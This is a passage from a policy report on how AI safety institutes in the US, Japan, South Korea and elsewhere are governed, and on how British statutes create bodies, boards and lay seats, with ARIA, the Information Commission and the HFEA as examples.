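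The Trump administration has cut more than 100 science advisory committees, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). One of them advised on long COVID, and its members included McCray, a 36-year-old patient who had hoped that her years of illness would be useful to the doctors and researchers. She had served for only a few months when an email ended the committee "effective immediately". The government can't end the National AI Advisory Committee as easily, because an Act requires it to exist, but its members have no say if it doesn't meet.

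### Balance and lay seats

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most outside groups that advise the American government. There are more than 1,000 of them. The groups must generally announce their meetings 15 days ahead and open them to the public, and they end after two years unless renewed, according to The Fulcrum.

The Act also requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. This doesn't guarantee the public a place, because the Act requires a mix of views without saying who must hold them. Suppose the Commerce Department set up a nine-member committee to advise CAISI, with three people from large AI companies, two from start-ups, two professors who disagreed about the risks, a security official from a state government and a lawyer from a digital rights group. The department could make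 a good case that this committee was balanced, even though all nine members would be professionals in AI or a related field.

The reference to functions weakens the rule further, because an agency can argue that a technical committee needs only a balance of technical opinion. For example, NIST's Visiting Committee meets under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, yet its own law calls it NIST's "private sector policy advisor" and, consistent with that function, requires a majority of its members to come from industry.

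Congress has sometimes been more specific. For a committee the president appoints to assess national science policy, the U.S. Code's *Membership of Committee* requires a balance of "business, labor, consumer, and public interest points of view". A consumer group could hold the president to that wording more easily than to "fairly balanced". But each member must also be "qualified and distinguished" in a field such as science, management or public affairs, so the consumer point of view would probably come from an expert on consumer policy rather than an ordinary consumer.

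A lay seat is easier to check than a balance requirement, because anyone can see whether a lay person holds it. Balance is a judgement about the whole committee, and the agency that picks the members makes that judgement first. The 1972 Act also covers only advisory committees, so officials would still make the decisions even if a committee were perfectly balanced.

### CAISI's influence in 2026

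A seat at CAISI would matter more if the center's findings affected what the government did, but in 2026 they often seem not to have. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them offline for a time, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reported that CAISI had only a peripheral part in these decisions. Its article was written while Fall was still in charge and argued for a stronger CAISI.

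The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable, but according to Transformer, the outcome came from a struggle among people close to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former AI adviser David Sacks. CAISI seems to have tested a model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. He later held technical meetings with Anthropic, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access.

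Nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's results. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This is another sign of CAISI's weak position, though a limited one, since CAISI may have reported problems that the companies kept private.

CAISI also lost some control over what it could publish. In May the Commerce Department removed a web page about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing assessments of models, Transformer reported. By August members of Congress were asking why. The center still published some work, so the ABC News article overstated the change when it said in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of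 the center's output includes an item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, and draft guidance that is open for comment until February 2027. The ban may have applied mainly to American models.

The center could become more important. Transformer noted reports that it would have a "crucial" role in voluntary standards for AI models, and Reuters described it as part of the administration's system for testing models before release. The plan to move its officials to the White House suggests that somebody there wants easy access to their knowledge. Kratsios, however, favors a narrower role. At a congressional hearing in January 2026, he said he wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk.

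The main decisions may be moving further from NIST. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force after a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the plan, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. A lay member of a CAISI board would have no seat on the force or the industry body.

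If CAISI had had a governing board with two lay members when the government blocked Mythos in 2026, those members might have approved the plan to test it and read the results before the public did. They would have had no vote on the export controls, and might have learned about them from the news. But the board could have voted to publish the results, and it could have objected when the White House removed Burns. If an Act had let the board choose the director, the White House would have had to get the board's agreement or find a way around it. At an institute with so little say in the main decisions, a lay seat would be most useful for protecting honest testing and letting the public see the results. An advisory seat would be less useful, because officials could ignore the members' advice.

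### CAISI's answers to the four questions

1. **Does it rest on an Act?** No. NIST does, but no Act establishes CAISI or defines its work, though there are bills that would.
2. **Is it a separate legal body?** No. It is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department.
3. **Does a board govern it?** Apparently not. Its acting director answers to the Commerce Secretary, White House officials have a growing role, and NIST's Visiting Committee only advises.
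4. **Must some seats go to lay people?** No. It has no governing seats, and neither of the two advisory committees nor the consortium reserves a place for a member of the public.

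## Japan's institute inside an existing agency, and institutes in other countries

More organisations help run the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) than help run AISI or CAISI. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public research organisations take part, and J-AISI's staff work inside one of the five. J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" in its annual report. A committee meets about once a month to discuss its work. The committee could easily be mistaken for a governing board, and neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have anything similar.

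Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, ordered the creation of an institute in December 2023, and it opened on 14 February 2024. The government put it inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), according to an industry ministry notice relayed by the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024). Because IPA already existed, the government did not need a new Act and could open the institute within about two months.

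### Three layers

J-AISI, which also publishes under the name AISI Japan, explains its structure with a chart. The July 2026 version, in AISI Japan's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026), has three layers:

- **A council of ministries**, led by Japan's Cabinet Office, considers the government's policy on AI safety and passes it down to J-AISI. (This Cabinet Office coordinates policy between Japanese ministries and has nothing to do with the British department of the same name.)
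- **A steering committee**, chaired by J-AISI's director, discusses J-AISI's projects. It reports plans and results up to the council.
- **A secretariat** inside IPA does the daily work.

Suppose the government becomes worried about chatbots that give medical advice. The council could make medical AI a priority. The steering committee would discuss what J-AISI should do, with a health ministry official present. The secretariat would then write a guide for hospitals, perhaps with researchers from one of the partner organisations.

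The council and the committee draw their members from the same twelve ministries and agencies: the Cabinet Office, the Cabinet Secretariat, the National Police Agency, the Digital Agency, and the ministries responsible for communications, foreign affairs, education and science, health, agriculture, industry, transport and defence. Some official lists have thirteen entries because the Cabinet Secretariat sends both its national security office and its cyber security office. An early chart in AISI Japan's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* leaves out the health, agriculture and transport ministries, which had joined by March 2025.

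The five research organisations are IPA, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, the research institute RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. All five are public bodies with partnership agreements to do joint research with J-AISI and advise it. IPA also hosts J-AISI.

The council has senior members, such as heads of ministry bureaus and presidents of research organisations, but it seldom meets. It held a 35-minute meeting in February 2024 and one-hour online meetings in June 2024 and March 2025, followed by informal meetings in summer 2025. One outsider, Yutaka Matsuo, an AI professor at the University of Tokyo, attended the June 2024 meeting, and the minutes list him separately from the members (Cabinet Office, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第２回）議事要旨*, 2024). The council is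 too distant and meets too rarely to govern J-AISI closely, so if any group does, it is the steering committee.

### Is the steering committee a board?

The committee's rules, AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (2025), are about a page long, plus a list of members. Under them, the committee deliberates on important matters in J-AISI's activities. Its members are the holders of 20 posts in ministries and agencies, such as the head of the foreign ministry's security policy division, and senior people from the five research organisations. A smaller group meets about once a week. It consists of the members from the Cabinet Office and three ministries (communications, science and industry) and some J-AISI staff.

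The committee resembles a board in several ways. It meets regularly and considers J-AISI's plans. Almost all of its members work outside J-AISI, so they would count as non-executives in the sense used here.

But the rules leave out most features of a governing board. They do not give the committee the power to approve a budget or to appoint or dismiss the director, and they do not mention votes. The director chairs the meetings, although a governing board would supervise her, and the member from IPA is J-AISI's own secretary general. The other members hold their seats because of their jobs. When the head of the security policy division moves to another post, the next head takes the seat and presumably also speaks for the foreign ministry.

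According to the early chart, the committee "reports to the Council", which sets the policy that the committee works within.

A governing board would normally have a large say in enlarging its institute, so the government's plans to expand J-AISI are a useful test of the steering committee's role. The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, ordered the expansion in December 2025, on the same day that a subcommittee of her party proposed one. The Cabinet Office then drafted a plan for strengthening J-AISI, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), which lists whom officials had consulted by April. They had met the smaller weekly group twice and interviewed the four partner organisations other than IPA, but the list does not include the full steering committee.

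The comments they received included a request for a continuing forum where the partner organisations could speak frankly, and a concern that there was nowhere to work out Japan's position on international cooperation. The partners already had seats on a committee that was supposed to meet every month, so at least some of the people consulted did not think the committee served these purposes.

The steering committee therefore seems to coordinate ministries rather than act as a governing board. It may have more influence in practice than its rules give it. A director would be unwise to start a project that the industry ministry's official had opposed, since that ministry helps to supervise IPA and passes on much of J-AISI's money. But this influence would come from the ministry, so an independent member would not have it.

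### Outsiders in J-AISI's work

The rules allow J-AISI to add members to the steering committee "as necessary" (in translation) and to invite others to attend. They do not require members to be officials or experts, so J-AISI could give a bus driver a seat without a change in the law, which the invented Southland could not do. But the rules do not require a lay member either, and nobody on the list is one. The more detailed chart in AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) still shows a committee made up of officials, at about the level of a division head, and the partner organisations.

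Outsiders take part below the level of the steering committee, which can set up subcommittees on particular subjects that may include experts and companies. More than 30 organisations have joined J-AISI's working group on testing AI in practice, which has teams for healthcare, robotics, data quality and product certification. About ten companies advise on its testing tool, and 11 industry groups have joined its discussions of AI security. About 100 people attended a public meeting about the tool in February 2026, in person or online, but this gave them no part in running the institute.

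J-AISI can also appoint advisers. The charts show them giving advice from outside the three layers, but do not name them.

A separate panel of experts advises the government on its national AI strategy but does not supervise J-AISI. The minutes of its April 2026 meeting, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回）議事概要* (2026), list 14 members, including J-AISI's director. Most of the others are professors, lawyers and technology executives. Yohei Sadoshima, who runs an agency for authors and manga artists, comes closest to being a lay member because he is from outside the AI industry. But he is better described as a member from an affected industry, since writers and artists have a direct interest in how AI companies use their work.

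J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at Sompo Holdings, an insurance company, which could create a conflict of interest. Sompo is not known as a developer of advanced models, so her outside job raises less concern than Ian Hogarth's shares in AI companies did. But J-AISI helps the industry ministry update Japan's AI guidelines for business, which cover companies that use AI as well as those that build it. An independent board could check that she stayed out of decisions affecting Sompo, which a committee she chairs is badly placed to do.

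### A host with its own statute

IPA is an *incorporated administrative agency*, a type of Japanese public body that is legally separate from the ministries that supervise it. A general law of 1999 makes every such agency a legal person, able to own property and sign contracts. Japan's parliament provided for IPA in a 1970 Act on the promotion of information processing. The industry ministry and the Digital Agency supervise it.

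The responsible minister appoints IPA's president and auditors, and the president appoints the other directors, senior managers who help to run the agency. The 1999 law puts the president in charge of the agency's business, rather than a board that decides by vote. IPA therefore shows that a public body can have an Act and a separate legal existence without a governing board that could include lay members.

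J-AISI has even less, because IPA's legal status does not extend to an institute inside it. J-AISI's funding, for example, went from the Cabinet Office to the industry ministry and then to IPA, according to the Cabinet Office's slides from early 2026, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. IPA and the ministry also had to adjust the pay rules before J-AISI could offer higher salaries. The government would need the Diet's approval to abolish IPA, but it could probably close or move J-AISI by administrative decision. The steering committee is no safer, since IPA and J-AISI issued its rules themselves.

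Like AISI and CAISI, J-AISI therefore has no Act, no separate legal existence, apparently no governing board, and no reserved lay seats. Like CAISI, it belongs to an organisation that does have an Act.

IPA recently changed its English name to the Innovation Platform Agency, which is why that name appears in J-AISI's July 2026 chart. IPA describes the change as part of a rebranding. Its initials and Japanese name are the same as before, so its legal form does not appear to have changed. A version of the old English name still appears in another list in the same chart and in the OECD's entry *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), added at the end of July.

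J-AISI's work touches on hospitals, farms, self-driving cars and weapons, and this arrangement helps it keep track of what the ministries for each are doing. It can also use laboratories that it could never afford to build. But the arrangement slows it down. J-AISI says in its annual report that its many partners have different rules for handling information, and that several layers of governance make it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. Adding a board on top would create another layer, which might be avoided by turning the steering committee into a smaller board with some independent members and clear powers.

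### The 2025 AI law and the plans for growth

Japan passed a general law on AI in 2025. According to *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers, the law has 28 articles and no penalties, and only one article is really addressed to companies. The law sets up an AI Strategy Headquarters, which includes the prime minister and the whole Cabinet, and requires the government to adopt a national plan for AI.

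The law does not appear to mention J-AISI, which was absent when Murakami went through the law's contents in a March 2026 presentation (村上 (2026), *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について*). But J-AISI does support work under the law. Article 16 has the government study AI-related risks, including cases where AI has violated people's rights, and J-AISI is to give technical help with subjects such as deepfakes and copyright.

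Instead, J-AISI appears in the national plans that the government makes under the law. In the first plan, which the Cabinet adopted in December 2025, the government promised to roughly double J-AISI's staff. In the second, from July 2026, it promised to strengthen the institute fundamentally, with more technical staff and better test facilities. The Cabinet Office and other ministries are also to create a system for using J-AISI's test results in laws, guidelines and the work of ministries. None of these measures gives J-AISI a new legal form or a board. If the system works, though, J-AISI's findings will have a more regular route into policy than CAISI's had in 2026, and a seat at the institute will bring more influence over policy.

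In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 staff at J-AISI, including people who also had jobs at IPA or RIKEN. It concluded that J-AISI lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. Outside companies such as NEC had developed the tool that J-AISI released under its own name in 2025. J-AISI had also not become a command centre for the national research organisations, and it was not checking models for hidden backdoors. The officials attributed these shortcomings to a lack of staff and money.

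The government has since provided more of both:

| | Earlier level | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31 (April 2026) | 60 in fiscal year 2026, then 100 by fiscal year 2028 |
| Supplementary budget | ¥380 million (fiscal year 2024) | ¥8.8 billion (fiscal year 2025) |

The larger budget is worth about £44 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used, but supplementary budgets do not necessarily recur. Takaichi's target was 200 people, to match AISI, but the Cabinet Office's roadmap covers only half that number and sets no date for the rest.

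The Cabinet Office was arranging for ministries to lend J-AISI 13 of its new staff for one or two years each. This lets J-AISI grow quickly and gives it people who understand how ministries work, which it needs. But an official from the transport ministry might help to assess an AI system for self-driving buses, which the ministry has spent years promoting, and then return to the ministry a year later. Lay members could ask awkward questions about such an assessment because their next job wouldn't depend on the ministry.

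The ruling party's subcommittee proposed that the Cabinet Office jointly supervise J-AISI's work and permanently share in funding it. The Cabinet Office noted in April that joint supervision would need a legal amendment, presumably to the legislation that determines who supervises IPA. It is unclear whether the government has introduced one. An amendment might put J-AISI's work into an Act for the first time, but its purpose would be to add another government supervisor, not a board.

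The Cabinet Office describes J-AISI as a neutral public third party that checks whether AI is safe. Yet it proposes that J-AISI's purpose be to provide the information and technology for trustworthy AI and to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Good safety testing could serve both aims, because people are more likely to use AI they trust. But J-AISI, like AISI, could find a serious fault in a model that its ministers want to promote.

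### Institutes in other countries

Japan's Cabinet Office sorts the main institutes into three groups. Britain and America have built up testing skills inside the government. The EU and France emphasise laws and market rules. Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely more on researchers and open-source software. The groups differ in where they put their institutes, but none clearly has an institute with a governing board.

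AISI Japan's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2025), an older edition of the English slides, treats the French and EU bodies as equivalents of an AI safety institute. The EU AI Office is also a regulator, so it is only loosely comparable to J-AISI.

| Country or body | Host | Legal basis | Board or advisory panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | An article of the AI Basic Act | No board in the article; a consortium of companies and universities works with the institute |
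| Canada | The federal industry department, with research partners | No Act of its own | No board known; a separate expert group advises the government on safe AI |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Designation by the government | No board of its own known; the university has trustees |
| India | The government's IndiaAI Mission, working with universities | A government programme | No board known |
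| France | A network of existing public bodies, led by two government offices | A government decision that created no new legal body | Government offices steer it |
| Australia | The federal industry department | A government decision | No board known |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | A Commission decision; the EU's AI Act gives it tasks | Three advisory groups, one of them called a board |

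An institute with "no board known" may still have one. Some of these institutes are very new and publish little about how they are run, so a small internal committee could easily go unnoticed. A governing board with public members would be harder to miss, because such appointments are usually announced.

The EU comes closest to having a board, at least in name. Its AI Act creates a European Artificial Intelligence Board with one representative from each member country. The board advises and assists the Commission and helps national authorities apply the law consistently. It does not run the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

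The same Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts and an advisory forum. The forum must include a balanced selection of industry, start-ups, smaller businesses, civil society and academia. This is more specific than the American rule that advisory committees must be "fairly balanced", because it lists the groups that must be included. But the Act requires the forum's members to have recognised expertise in AI, so a consumer organisation could send its AI specialist but not an ordinary member without that expertise, even one who had lost a job because of a faulty AI system.

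Nanyang Technological University, which hosts Singapore's institute, has a board of trustees. The board oversees the whole university, including its teaching, buildings and thousands of staff. A lay trustee could ask about the institute, much as a member of NIST's Visiting Committee could ask about CAISI, but would have little time for it.

A government can announce an institute by grouping existing bodies under a new name. France did this with bodies including its cyber security agency and the computing research institute Inria. The members keep their own laws, staff and managers. This arrangement resembles J-AISI's partnerships and raises the same difficulty for anyone who wants a lay seat, because the people on a central board might not control the laboratories that do the work.

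### South Korea's institute and the AI Basic Act

AI safety institutes generally have no statute, and South Korea's is the clearest exception. It opened in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Article 12 of the Act, as passed, deals with an AI safety research institute.

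The article allows the minister for science and communications technology to operate the institute, and allows the government to pay for its work. The work it lists includes analysing risks, developing ways to test AI, helping to write standards, cooperating with other countries and supporting the Act's safety requirements for powerful AI systems. The article leaves other details of how the institute operates to a presidential decree, which the government can issue without a new Act.

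This gives the South Korean institute a stronger legal position than AISI, CAISI or J-AISI. An Act lists its main tasks, so a minister who wanted to turn it into an office for promoting Korean AI companies would have to explain how that fitted the list. Officials can cite a legal provision when they ask for its budget. The article also connects the institute to developers' legal duties, while most of the work of the other three depends on voluntary cooperation.

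But under the article, the minister "may" operate an institute, and does not have to. The article would probably not stop a future minister who lost interest in AI safety from letting the institute shrink or close. An Act that said "there shall be an institute" would offer much stronger protection.

Article 12 also does not make the institute a separate legal body, create a board for it, set out who should lead it or reserve a place for lay people. The host laboratory is a separate legal body, and it belongs to a group of state-funded research institutes under a national research council that has a board. Like the trustees in Singapore, that board is far removed from the institute's daily work.

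South Korea's AI Basic Act creates a national committee on AI under the president and includes experts from outside the government on it. So the National Assembly was willing to write a committee with outside members into law, but it put that committee in charge of national AI policy and left the institute to the minister.

The answer for South Korea is therefore a qualified yes to the first of the four questions and no to the other three. Its arrangement is a rather weaker version of the one in fictional Northland, whose parliament gave its institute an Act but no board. A presidential decree could set up a steering committee with lay members for South Korea's institute, but a later decree could remove them.

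## How a statute creates a body, a board and a lay seat

Parliament could pass a one-sentence Act for AISI, requiring a minister to maintain an institute to test advanced AI models. AISI would then have a statutory basis, but it would still be a directorate, and its directors would still answer to the same officials and ministers. Parliament would have to add clauses to create a separate legal body, a board or a seat for a member of the public. Existing British Acts contain examples of such clauses.

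### An Act without a new body

British Acts usually give duties and powers to "the Secretary of State", which can mean any of the senior ministers with that title. Officials then do the work in the minister's name. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 does this several times. The government's explanatory notes to the Act describe a duty to monitor data protection in other countries, which Parliament gave to the minister without creating an agency for it. If a country's standards fall too far, the minister has to amend or revoke the rules that let British organisations send personal data there freely.

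A duty to maintain an AI safety institute could work in the same way. If the Act required that a minister "must" maintain AISI, the minister could not lawfully close it without going back to Parliament. Under South Korea's law, the minister only "may" operate an institute. But a minister could meet a duty to maintain AISI with five staff and a small office. To prevent that, Parliament would also have to list the institute's tasks or protect its budget.

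An Act can also give ministers power over companies without creating a body. Under the same 2025 Act, a minister who reasonably suspects that a supplier of health service software is breaking an information standard can send it a written notice. The minister can use the notice to ask the supplier to comply and to provide evidence, and must allow at least 28 days. The minister can also name the supplier publicly, or direct another public body to send the notices.

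The Act goes further for the National Underground Asset Register, a map of buried pipes and cables. The minister can impose a financial penalty on someone who fails to supply required information for the register or supplies false information. The minister must first give a warning and time to respond, and the person can appeal to a tribunal.

If Parliament reworded the law on pipes to cover AI models, it would have most of a law on access to them. AISI's staff could demand access to a model in the minister's name, and a developer that refused would face a fine. Had such a law been in force and required access before launch, Anthropic could not lawfully have launched Mythos 5.1 in Britain without giving AISI access. The law would make AISI much more powerful without adding anyone to oversee it.

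### The Information Commissioner: a legal body of one person

*Body corporate* is the formal name for a separate legal body. Most consist of several people, but a *corporation sole* consists of one office-holder at a time. When the holder leaves, the successor automatically takes over the same contracts and duties.

Britain's data protection regulator was a corporation sole until September 2026. The Data Protection Act 2018 kept the Information Commissioner in that form and provided that neither the Commissioner nor the office's staff were servants of the Crown. The government had to select the Commissioner on merit after an open competition, and the monarch then made the appointment. The regulator therefore had a separate legal existence and considerable independence, but the Act did not give it a board.

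The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had a Management Board. According to the ICO's *Scheme of Delegations*, the regulator's functions belonged to the Commissioner personally, and the Commissioner had delegated strategic leadership to the board. The board therefore had this role by the Commissioner's choice, and a later Commissioner could presumably have withdrawn it.

John Edwards, the Commissioner and the office's only office-holder, stepped back on 26 February 2026 while an independent investigation examined his conduct. When the investigation ended in June, the ICO (2026) made temporary changes to how it carried out his responsibilities. DSIT, rather than the ICO, had to decide what should happen to him, because he was accountable to Parliament and was not an ICO employee. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told Parliament that the investigators had upheld multiple allegations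 and that Edwards had resigned (Nandy (2026), in *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance*). If a board had held the regulator's powers, the other members could have continued to use them.

Parliament had already decided to replace the office, for which it needed four sections of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025:

- Section 117 creates a body corporate called the Information Commission.
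- Section 118 abolishes the office of Information Commissioner.
- Section 119 transfers the Commissioner's functions to the Commission.
- Section 120 lets the minister transfer property, rights and liabilities, including employment contracts.

A schedule (an appendix with the same legal force as the rest of the Act) sets the rules for the board. According to the explanatory notes, it gives the Commission between 3 and 14 members, chosen on merit after an open competition. Non-executive members must outnumber executives as far as practicable. Ministers also had to amend older laws that referred to the Commissioner. In March 2026 Lord Leong presented regulations to do this to a House of Lords committee and told peers that the new members would make decisions collectively (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026)).

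The change took effect on 30 September 2026. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) names seven non-executive members and an interim chief executive. The Act had provided for the last Commissioner to become the first chair, but Edwards had resigned, and the government was still recruiting a chair when the Commission began work. The Commission took over the regulator's powers unchanged.

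The explanatory notes do not mention lay seats. Privacy Laws & Business' *IC Board members named as part of broader data policy planning* points out that the new non-executives have varied experience, but none in data protection law. That makes them outsiders to the profession, and some might do what people want lay members to do. But if ministers simply picked the best applicants, the next seven could all be data protection lawyers, whereas a lay seat would have to go to an outsider each time.

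The new board also does not guarantee that the Commission will be well run, because a board does not by itself change how people treat each other at work. Events under the old structure led Nandy to appoint a barrister, Karon Monaghan, in November to review the Commission's culture, accountability and governance. Monaghan will look at how the Commission handles concerns and works with Nandy's department, and should report in early 2027.

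### ARIA: a board without lay seats

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 sets up ARIA, which funds research with a high risk of failure. Section 1 uses almost the same words that Parliament later used for the Information Commission: "A body corporate called the Advanced Research and Invention Agency is established." A schedule then provides that ARIA "is to consist of" executive and non-executive members. Legally, these members are ARIA, and everyone else works for it. By giving the body several members, Parliament created a board without needing a separate clause.

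ARIA's executive members are the chief executive, the chief finance officer and two to five others. Its non-executive members are a chair, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and anyone else the minister appoints. The minister must appoint enough non-executives to outnumber the executives. ARIA therefore needs at least five non-executives if it has the minimum of four executives, for a total of at least nine members, and at least eight non-executives if it has the maximum of seven executives.

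Non-executives may not be in the majority at every meeting. Half the members are enough to hold a meeting, so on a board of nine, four executives and one non-executive could meet and take decisions.

The Act does not require any lay members. It does not demand particular experience of the ordinary non-executives, so the minister could appoint lay people but could also fill every place with professors and investors. The only non-executive seat tied to a particular job belongs to the Chief Scientific Adviser, who is a scientist and a government official.

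Some peers wanted to reserve other seats. Baroness Randerson's amendment to the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* would have added a representative each of the Welsh government, the Scottish government and the Northern Ireland Executive to the list of members, but the Act does not contain it. A lay seat would need a similar line in that list.

ARIA could give the public a role without a change in the law. It can set up committees that include people from outside ARIA, and can delegate any of its functions to those committees. For example, a committee of patients and carers could choose which projects to fund in a medical programme. But ARIA decides whether to have such a committee, and could later close it.

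Non-executives on ARIA's board have limited security, because the minister can remove them for long absence, for being unable or unfit to do the job, or on any other grounds the minister "considers appropriate". The minister can also give orders to ARIA on grounds of national security.

ARIA itself is better protected. No minister can use the Act's power to dissolve it until 2032, ten years after the Act passed, and even then both Houses of Parliament must approve. Burnham needed no such approval to move AISI. A similar clause would give AISI time to establish itself, though Parliament could still pass another Act to abolish it sooner.

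### The dispute over ARIA's chair

Matt Clifford had chaired ARIA since it began in 2022. His new job at Anthropic was managing director of international affairs, which covers the company's dealings with governments outside North America, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. He intended to do both jobs.

Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July 2026. They used the government's code of conduct for board members to assess whether they could manage the conflict of interest, and agreed safeguards with him in August. He would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and could not use information from ARIA to help the company. The public found out about the job on 2 September.

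Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah sent her House of Commons letter. Besides asking about safeguards, she asked what assessment the government had made before it let Clifford stay, and how it would stop him from sharing commercially valuable information. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal. This was a good question because much of ARIA's research involves AI, so a chair who stayed out of every decision that might matter to an AI company would miss a large part of the work.

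Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. He wrote that he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

After Matt Clifford resigned, Liam Byrne put six questions to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked when Clifford had told Reynolds about the job, what the arrangement with Anthropic was, how officials had assessed the conflict and whether they had considered how it would look to the public. He also asked whether the government would publish its assessments and review its rules on moves between senior public roles and technology companies. Byrne complained that the department had not told his committee directly about the resignation.

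The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied to Onwurah on 18 September, setting out the dates and the August safeguards (McDonald, 2026). He agreed that Clifford would stay as chair until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. During those weeks ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look at how the department could handle conflicts better. He did not say what sort of conflict would be too serious for safeguards. The government does not appear to have named a new chair by early December.

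ARIA's Act lets the minister make regulations on how members should deal with conflicts of interest, but does not bar the chair from working for a company in a field that ARIA funds. McDonald's letter relied instead on the code of conduct and on terms that officials had negotiated with Clifford. Because those terms were private at first, MPs could object only after Anthropic had announced the job. If the Act had included a clause on such jobs, Clifford, the officials and MPs would have known in advance whether he could hold both posts.

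### The fertility authority: a limit on insiders

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) describe it as a body corporate under an Act of 1990 and a non-departmental public body. A minister appoints its board members, as at ARIA, but Parliament also limited how many of HFEA's members could come from the field it regulates.

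The rule appears in the part of the Act headed *Schedule 1 The Authority*. It defines three groups of insiders:

- anyone who is or has been a registered doctor, in any branch of medicine
- anyone who is or has been concerned with keeping or using eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body
- anyone who is or has been directly concerned with commissioning or funding research of that kind, or who has actively taken part in a decision to do so

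None of these people can be chair or deputy chair. The minister must also make sure that "at least one-third but fewer than half of the other members" are insiders, including at least one from the first group and one from the second.

On a board of twelve, the chair and deputy chair are outsiders, which leaves ten other members. At least a third but fewer than half of those ten must be insiders, which means more than three and fewer than five, so the minister has to appoint exactly four. The other eight board members, including the chair and deputy chair, come from outside the field.

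Boards of other sizes can leave the minister some choice:

| Whole board | Members other than chair and deputy | Insiders required | Outsiders, including chair and deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 14 | 12 | 4 or 5 | 9 or 10 |
| 20 | 18 | 6 to 8 | 12 to 14 |

The rule always gives outsiders a majority and insiders a substantial minority, which addresses the common worry that lay members will push out people who understand the subject.

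The schedule defines insiders and limits their number, which avoids the difficulty of defining an ordinary member of the public. It doesn't use the word "lay", and an outsider may still be a distinguished professional. The minister could give all eight outsider places on a board of twelve to barristers, accountants and bishops. A bus driver would be eligible for any of them, including the chair, but would have no better claim than a judge. If Parliament wanted people without professional standing on the board, it would have to provide for them in some other way.

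The HFEA's Act is also stricter than ARIA's about conflicts of interest. A chair or deputy chair loses the post on becoming "disqualified for appointment to it". On that wording, a chair who took a job running a fertility clinic's embryo laboratory would stop being chair at once, with no assessment by officials or decision by the minister. A member with an interest in a licence must declare it and, with limited exceptions, stay out of the decision. If the member takes part anyway, the decision has no effect. The minister also has less freedom to remove members than at ARIA. The schedule allows removal only for six months' absence or for being unable or unfit to do the job, though matters such as bankruptcy disqualify a member automatically.

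Suppose Parliament copied the membership rule for an AISI board of twelve, and defined insiders as people who had worked on advanced AI or funded its development. Yoshua Bengio could have one of the four insider seats. Ian Hogarth's past investments in AI companies would rule him out as chair. Clifford's job at Anthropic would rule him out too if the definition also covered people who represent AI companies.

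A lay member would be harder to define for AI than for medicine, where doctors appear on an official register. AI has no such register, and so many people now use it at work that a broad definition of an insider could include a teacher who had built a homework chatbot. A very narrow one would let an AI company's former head of public relations take a lay seat. Parliament would probably have to name the kinds of company and work that counted, and let ministers update the list by regulation.

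### "Must", "may" and "have regard to"

The HFEA rule is effective partly because it requires the minister to "secure" a result. Anyone can check whether the minister has done so by counting the members. Many other membership clauses are weaker.

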